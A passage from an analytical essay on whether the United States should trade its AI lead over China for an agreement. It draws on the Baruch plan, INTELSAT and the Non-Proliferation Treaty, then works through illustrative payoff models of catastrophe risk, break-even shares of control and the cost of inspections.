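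Stimson wanted the United States to offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The United States would lock up its existing bombs if all three agreed that none would use one without the others' consent. The three countries might also share civil uses of atomic energy. Stimson admitted that the Soviets might get a bomb slightly sooner this way. Patterson supported the plan in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and pointed out that it didn't include revealing how to make the weapon.

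Truman's cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the Department of Energy, the discussion was mostly about sharing information on the bomb, which wasn't the core of the plan. Polls that month found that about 70 percent of the public, and over 90 percent of the congressmen questioned, opposed sharing atomic secrets.

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, meanwhile tried the opposite approach, going to a conference of foreign ministers in London expecting the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference achieved little. This is some evidence against Anthropic's expectation that a commanding lead would give the United States leverage over Beijing. But it was only one conference, and the Soviets had little reason to think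 the United States would use the bomb against a wartime ally over the matters under discussion.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the Baruch plan

Truman decided to work through the United Nations, against Stimson's advice. Bush drew up a plan in which countries would first open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information under inspection, and finally use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy.

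In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and others, concluded that inspecting national programmes wouldn't be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own all the uranium mines and dangerous plants and spread them among countries, so that no country would gain too much if the agreement collapsed. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described the American monopoly as consisting of bombs, factories, raw materials, skilled staff and know-how gained only by making the weapons. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in phases once the authority existed.

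The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN in June. It promised violators swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, and no country could have vetoed it. It would also have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed or gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped partway after giving up little.

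A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and that the veto remain. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

The two plans differed over who would take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have had to reveal their resources while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before they could be sure what the Soviets were building. But this disagreement may not have been decisive. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 both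 were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

The Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence about whether a leader should trade its lead while it is large. Truman never made the direct offer to the Soviet Union that Stimson proposed, and relations were much worse by the time Baruch presented his plan. We can't tell whether an offer in September 1945 would have succeeded.

The case does show how a disagreement about the length of a lead can prevent a deal. If each year of monopoly is worth the same, a leader who expects it to last 20 more years should ask five times as much for giving it up as one who expects four. Stalin had spies in the American project and had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he presumably expected to catch up far sooner than Groves thought he would, and would have offered much less.

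The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their long-range nuclear weapons until 1972. By then the Soviet arsenal could destroy the United States, and a lead in numbers was worth much less. This timing fits neither the advice to trade early nor the advice to widen the lead first. The case also isn't an encouraging model, since the world's nuclear arsenal had grown from over 100 bombs in 1949 to over 10,000 by 1959.

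### INTELSAT

The United States launched its first communications satellite in 1958, and the Soviet Union followed in April 1965. American satellites still had more capacity than Soviet ones in the 1980s. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company under congressional oversight, to build a global network. In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly allied countries set up INTELSAT under an interim agreement.

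Comsat managed the network and held 60.1 percent of the votes. The most important decisions, such as launches, required 72.6 percent, 12.5 points more than Comsat held. The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed the support of some partners for the most important ones. European members disliked this arrangement and complained that Comsat steered business to American aerospace companies.

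Other members gained bargaining power as the network spread. They owned and ran the Earth stations in their own countries, which cost more than the satellites, and France eventually developed its own launchers to avoid depending on American ones. INTELSAT's members concluded the definitive agreements in 1971 and brought them into force in 1973. Under these agreements, Comsat's share of the votes fell to 40 percent, which left the United States as the largest member but without its former majority. Comsat also agreed to give up management gradually.

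If we treat a country's share of the votes as its share of the network's value, the United States was better off with 40 percent than with 60.1 percent as long as the new terms made the network at least one and a half times as valuable. That was plausible because a satellite link needs a station at each end, so every country that joined gave Americans another place to call.

The United States taught other countries how to build Earth stations, down to which reference books to keep. But it didn't share launch sites, because the rockets and launch pads were similar to those for long-range missiles. Between 1965 and 1983, every INTELSAT satellite launched from Cape Canaveral. Cheap access to the network also gave other countries less reason to build their own systems, which they could have used for military communications.

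The United States extended this bargain to its opponents. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania were using INTELSAT Earth stations. American officials wanted to draw the Soviets into the network, and the CIA thought that the rival Soviet system couldn't compete worldwide. But in 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to selling station equipment to China because it would improve Chinese military communications.

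INTELSAT supports part of Anthropic's argument, because a lead of several years let the United States set the initial terms. Stafford and Trager's model would predict that a leader that far ahead might refuse to share at all, but each new INTELSAT partner made the leader's own product better. This is much less true of AI, since an American model works just as well if nobody in China uses it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

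In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear states could rise sharply within a decade, but it didn't. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* presents a model of technology sharing that follows the treaty's bargain. It reports that about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons but only nine have. The other 31 or so have chosen not to close the gap. Stafford and Trager think civil nuclear aid was an important reason why Egypt didn't develop weapons and Ukraine didn't keep the Soviet ones on its territory.

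The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Some countries capable of building them, such as Germany and Japan, also rely on American protection. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states had tested weapons by 1964, before the treaty existed. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The countries that accepted reactors in exchange for a promise not to build weapons may have been mostly those that wanted them least.

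Critics of the bargain, including the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, worry that civil aid spread the ability to build weapons. Reactors produce plutonium, plants that enrich uranium for fuel can enrich it further for bombs, and trained engineers can work on either power or weapons. American military planners warned in the 1940s that a country with atomic power for industry would be close to having a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

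Defenders of the aid can reply that countries might have built the same facilities without it, outside any inspection. The aid probably made some countries better able to build weapons and others less inclined to. Whether supplying reactors is wise depends on whether the recipient mostly wants electricity or a bomb.

Ukraine's experience may also matter to Beijing. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the warheads, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia has since invaded it. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the United States would keep its promises once China had closed its own frontier AI programme.

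### What carries over to AI

INTELSAT partly shows how governments can make promises about things that private companies own. Truman could have promised to lock up the atomic bombs because his government owned them. INTELSAT rested on two agreements in 1964, one that governments signed and another for the telecommunications companies that would pay for the network and run it. An AI agreement could have the same structure, with the United States and China making the promises and the companies contracting separately to carry them out. But the telecommunications companies expected to profit from a larger network, whereas Anthropic would lose customers to a stronger Chinese competitor, so it would need compensation or a legal obligation.

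Groves's mistake is also easy to repeat. American analysts judged Soviet progress largely by uranium, the input that the United States controlled, as it controls advanced chips today. An analyst who knew only that China has about an eighth of the world's AI compute might put it years behind, though its models trail by four to eight months. But anyone can test a published Chinese model, while the Americans couldn't see inside Soviet laboratories. The main risk today is misjudging unreleased models and how the lead will change.

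Uranium and chips also differ in a way that favours the United States. Once a country has enough uranium for a bomb, the monopoly is over. But more compute is still useful to China after it has a good model, so chip controls can keep slowing it down.

The largest difference from AI is that none of these technologies sped up its own research. An atomic bomb didn't help physicists design the next one, and a satellite didn't help engineers build a better one. The Soviets were four years behind in 1949, but the American lead didn't itself make American research faster. With strong compounding returns, a four-year lead in AI would probably be insurmountable. The shrinking American lead in bombs is therefore a poor guide to a lead in AI if AI comes to do most of the research.

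A country could also feel reasonably safe without matching its rival's nuclear arsenal, as long as it could strike back after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level of AI at which further progress stops mattering to a country's safety. If no such level exists, the United States and China may never reach the kind of balance that made the agreements of 1972 possible.

Under both INTELSAT and the NPT, the leading states shared one part of a technology and kept another. The United States shared Earth stations but not launchers, and the nuclear powers shared reactors but not warheads. This is harder with AI because the same model can help to design a medicine or a weapon. A leader could share access and keep the weights, or share older models and keep the newest, but the rival would still gain some military use from what it received. Critics of nuclear aid found the same problem with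 reactors, even though a reactor is much easier to tell from a bomb than a civilian use of AI is from a military one.

The bargains that worked were also mostly with countries other than the leader's main rival. The United States built INTELSAT with its allies, and the nuclear powers made their offer to states without nuclear weapons. The one attempt to share control with the main rival, in 1946, failed. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the NPT because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Washington and Beijing could likewise offer other countries access to AI in exchange for restraint, without either giving its lead to the other. This would do little about their own race, just as the NPT didn't stop the Soviet arsenal from growing into the 1980s.

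## A worked comparison of sharing with holding alone

The Cold War cases are too few, and too unlike AI, to show how much a lead is worth, but a worked example can show what its worth depends on. The illustrative example below takes its payoffs from *Agreements Have a Clock*, in which a government values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at a further 4, and loses both in a catastrophe. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of these two values.

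If the leader holds alone, both countries race. The race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and costs each country 0.8. Sharing here means that both stop racing and agree on how to divide control. The risk then falls to 10 percent and the cost to 0.2. Let x be the share of control the leader expects if it races, and s its share under the agreement. The leader's payoffs are:

- holding alone: 0.6 × (1 + 4x) − 0.8 = 2.4x − 0.2
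- sharing: 0.9 × (1 + 4s) − 0.2 = 0.7 + 3.6s

In Gan's model, each country has the same share of control whether it races or cooperates, so letting the two countries trade control extends the model.

### The break-even share

The two payoffs are equal when s = 2x/3 − 0.25. A leader that expects half the control from a race breaks even with about 8 percent, and one that expects 90 percent breaks even with 35 percent.

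These shares are low because safety and saved costs are worth so much in the example. At even odds, racing is worth 1.0 to the leader. An agreement that gave it no control would still be worth 0.7, so the leader needs only enough control to make up the other 0.3.

The follower makes the same calculation with 1 − x in place of x. At even odds it also needs 8 percent of control, so it would concede up to 92 percent. If it expects only a 10 percent chance of winning a race, racing is worth 0.04 to it and an agreement that gives it no control is worth 0.7, so it would concede all control.

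The comparison depends heavily on the 40 percent risk, which many people would call too high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses 15 percent, a judgment based partly on surveys that it warns are very uncertain. In one survey of over 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. With a 15 percent risk, holding alone is worth 0.05 + 3.4x.

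| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Leader's expected share from racing | Least the leader should accept | Most the follower would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 8% | 92% |
| 40% | 90% | 35% | 100% |
| 15% | 50% | 29% | 71% |
| 15% | 90% | 67% | 100% |

At a 40 percent risk, the two countries together get 2.0 from racing and 5.0 from sharing, whatever x is. A larger lead moves the split in the leader's favour but leaves the joint gain from sharing at 3.0. If both sides can enforce the terms, whether a deal exists depends on the savings in risk and cost, not on the size of the lead.

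Political scientists make the same argument about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the point that because wars are costly, there should be settlements both sides prefer to fighting. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, concludes that the stronger side should get more in a settlement but that its strength doesn't make war more likely.

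If racing were as safe as sharing and cost no more, an agreement would create no surplus to divide. Either option would be worth to the leader 0.7 plus 3.6 times its share, so the leader would demand at least x, the follower would demand at least 1 − x, and neither would gain by signing.

As in the earlier example of a widening lead, the joint gain from sharing shrinks if a longer lead also makes the race safer. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent and the risk falls from 40 to 15 percent, its break-even share rises from 8 to 67 percent and the joint gain falls from 3.0 to 1.5.

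When a race is dangerous, a deal can exist even if both sides are optimistic about winning. With a 40 percent risk, a deal exists even if each side is certain that it would win, because each would accept a share of about 42 percent. With a 15 percent risk, a deal exists only if the shares that the two sides expect from a race add up to less than about 144 percent. If avoiding the race saved nothing, that limit would be 100 percent.

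Fearon explains why talking may not correct excessive optimism. Each government knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each can get better terms by exaggerating. With AI, both can exaggerate the capabilities of their unreleased models.

All of this depends on enforcement. Without enforcement, as in *The IAEA Solution*, the size of the gap can determine whether the states reach any deal.

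### From a lead to the odds of winning

The formula takes x as its input, so a lead in months must first be converted to x. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does this with a logistic curve, x = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the leader's advantage in compute, research and economic size, and σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. When the leader has no advantage, x is 50 percent.

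An advantage of 0.22 on the paper's scale gives a 90 percent chance of winning if σ is 0.1 and a 75 percent chance if σ is 0.2. In the example with a 40 percent risk, the break-even shares are 35 and 25 percent respectively. The same lead can therefore justify different demands, depending on how predictable the race is. As σ approaches zero, even a tiny lead brings the chance of winning close to 100 percent.

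The paper gives no way to convert months into Δ, so readers cannot derive a value of x from the current American lead of four to eight months.

### Who gains from waiting

Suppose the leader would expect 70 percent of control from a race today, and the two countries split the gain from sharing equally. Each country then gains 1.5, which requires giving the leader 63 percent of control. The table shows what happens if they wait a year and the odds change.

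| Leader's expected share in a year | Leader's share if they sign today | Leader's share if they sign in a year | Who gains from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 50% | Follower |
| 90% | 63% | 77% | Leader |

Either way, waiting a year moves 13 points of control, worth 0.48, to the side whose odds improve. But a catastrophe could happen during that year. Ignoring the costs of a further year, the leader in the second row should wait only if the chance of a catastrophe is below about 13 percent, and the follower in the first row should wait if it is below about 18 percent.

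In Gan's full-speed scenario, the risk is about 15 percent in the first year of the takeoff, which is close to both figures, and about 65 percent in the last three months. Holding out for better terms is therefore a fair gamble early in that scenario but a very bad one near the end.

As before, a decline that both governments foresee already lowers x today, so the leader can't get 63 percent by hurrying. A side gains from waiting if it will look stronger in a year than its rival now expects. A leader that expects to do worse than its rival predicts should therefore sign quickly, while one with an excellent unreleased model should wait or reveal it.

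Governments can also hide that they are waiting. Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, argues that a state whose power is growing can stall talks and pass the delay off as unavoidable. An AI agreement would give such a state good excuses, since Plan A's monitoring devices alone might take one or two years to develop. A government with improving odds would have little reason to speed up that work.

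In the standard models, a rising state has an interest in peace while it grows. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway. So a country whose position is improving won't necessarily be patient.

### When the odds jump

With compounding returns, the odds may change abruptly. Suppose the leader expects 60 percent of control while its lead is under nine months, and 95 percent once it passes nine. At that threshold, its break-even share rises from 15 to 38 percent, and its share under an equal split of the gain rises from 57 to 80 percent. A leader eight months ahead would have a strong reason to delay signing for another month.

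If compounding also raises the value of control from 4 to 40, the break-even share above the threshold is 61 percent instead of 38 percent, because the saved costs and the value of survival stay the same.

Nobody knows where such a threshold is, so the jump is less abrupt. A leader eight months ahead that thinks there is a 50 percent chance it has already passed the threshold should put x at 77.5 percent, which makes its break-even share about 27 percent. The jump comes when both sides learn whether the leader has passed the threshold.

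If the leader can't bind itself in advance, a jump can also destroy a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even between countries that know everything about each other. The country about to become stronger can't secure peace by promising generous terms later, because its rival knows that, once stronger, that country will have no reason to keep the promise.

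We can apply Powell's condition to the same jump. Suppose control is worth 1 a year for ever, and an attack on the leader's AI programme would settle the contest at today's odds but destroy a fifth of that value.

1. If the follower attacks now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning what is left, or 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 a year.
2. If it waits, the leader's odds rise to 95 percent. The leader could then get 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 a year by fighting, so it won't accept less, and the follower keeps 0.24.
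3. The most the leader can offer beforehand is everything in the first year, worth 1. The follower still comes out behind within ten years.

A follower that cares enough about the long run attacks when the shift in the odds, multiplied by the share of value that survives a fight, is larger than the share a fight destroys. Here it attacks, because 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 is larger than 0.2. If a fight would destroy 30 percent of the value, the follower would do better to wait.

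The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same 35 points came as seven points a year over five years, each step would be worth only 0.056, well below the 0.2 that a fight destroys. The terms of a deal would change as the gains compounded, but each year the leader could make an offer that the follower would rather accept than fight. A sudden jump can make peace impossible unless somebody can hold the leader to its word.

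*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models by Fearon and Powell to this problem. A country that expects a decisive advantage tries to show beforehand that it won't use the advantage against its rival's sovereignty, so that the rival doesn't attack first. The signal works only if a country that intended to abuse its advantage would lose too much by sending it. A speech would not meet this condition, but giving up sole control of some data centres might.

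### What enforcement costs

So far the example has treated enforcement as free. Gan's agreement game puts a price on it, for a joint pause in which each country would get half of the control either way. Each government can keep the pause or secretly advance, and its payoff depends on what the other does:

- 3.2 if it advances and the other doesn't respond
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

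Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0. With inspections, a follower can still advance secretly. If inspectors find out before it catches up, the leader restarts and the follower gets 1.0. Otherwise the follower gets 3.2.

The follower is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of discovery, q, satisfies 2.5 = 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q), so q = 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Inspections can deter cheating even if they would miss it about two times in three, because the follower would lose about twice as much if caught as it would gain if undetected.

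At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months before a cheating follower would catch up. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, after two years that time falls to 5.74 months.

A shorter time calls for more frequent inspections, and each government will pay at most 1.5 for them, the difference between cooperating and racing.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time if the follower starts cheating | Cost of enough inspections, per country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
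|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, and the agreement stops being worth more than that at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Cooperation can last until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but it can't begin if they cost twice as much. Cooperation ends earlier, at month 14.8, if the leader needs a month to restart after a discovery, and at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

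The two countries can also make cooperation last longer by each doing the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors check it. This makes the pause safer without making cheating more rewarding. Gan's simulation suggests that matched research would cut the risk of a long joint pause by about a third. Cutting the game's 10 percent risk by that much raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

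These dates rest on some generous assumptions. Gan fixes the time the follower has to catch a cheating leader at 12 months, but that time may shrink too. If it does, and a head start worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4. On the other hand, Gan's game assumes that a follower gains a great deal by overtaking a paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

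Deterrence may also not be enough for a nervous government. If it wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, it would have to spend about 5.2 on inspections at the start, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it.

The cost of inspections also raises the break-even shares. If the leader pays 0.86 under the agreement, it needs 32 percent of control at even odds, instead of 8 percent. When it expects 90 percent from a race, it needs 59 percent instead of 35. This correction is rough because the right amount of inspection depends on how the two countries divide control.

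### If the risk estimates are wrong

Some governments will think 15 percent is too high as well. Suppose racing is as dangerous as sharing, at 10 percent. The leader's break-even share is then x minus about 17 points, or 33 percent at even odds and 73 percent at 90 percent odds. The whole gain from sharing now comes from the 0.6 that each country saves on development. Those savings exist only if both countries stop building. If the leader keeps developing AI under the agreement, as it would in Stafford and Trager's bargain, it saves little and should demand nearly all of x.

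Others think sharing is more dangerous because it puts powerful technology into more hands. If sharing carries a 15 percent risk and racing a 10 percent risk, and neither saves money, a leader with even odds of winning the race needs 54 percent of the benefits to prefer sharing. The follower also needs 54 percent, so no split satisfies both.

Enforcement is also harder to justify when the race looks safer. With a 15 percent risk, racing at even odds is worth 1.75, so cooperation adds only 0.75, less than the 0.86 that inspections cost at the start. Inspectors would also have to catch cheating more often, since a caught follower would return to a race it fears less. Inspections would need to cost well under half of what Gan assumes. Gan's test gives a similar result. Cooperation barely lasts beyond the first day at the usual inspection cost, and until month 5.3 at half the cost, if full-speed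 development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75.

Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equal competitors' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, and safety research advances half as fast as the competitors could. Both do better by slowing to the pace of safety research only if racing would carry a disaster rate above about 10 percent a year.

Even a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence may not stop a government from building it if that government expects its rival to go ahead. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a United States that sees this much risk would still build it, if it behaves as realist theories of international politics predict. But in that paper the outcome is stable whether both countries race or both cooperate, so the choice depends heavily on what each expects the other to do.

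The higher the estimated risks of a race, the less control a leader needs from an agreement to prefer it to racing. With the risks in Gan's takeoff scenario, 80 percent in a race and 2.3 percent after a 36-month joint pause, a leader certain to win the race would get 0.2 from racing and about 0.78 from an agreement that gave it no control. But the threat to restart such a deadly race isn't believable at first, so at the usual inspection cost an agreement can sustain itself only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

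A leader that holds alone doesn't have to race at full speed. In the same scenario, a leader that spends 5 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety cuts the global risk from 80 to 41 percent while the follower keeps racing. A cautious leader therefore has less to gain from a deal than a reckless one. Another form of caution, a monthly ceiling on risk, lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the global risk to 97 percent, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

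A government's values can matter more than its forecasts. Suppose it values survival at 4 and control at 1, the reverse of the values used so far. It should then give up all control rather than race, even if the race carries only a 15 percent risk and it expects to win 90 percent of the control. The margin is small, 3.4 against about 3.37, but in the same position a government that valued control at 4 and survival at 1 would demand 67 percent of the control.
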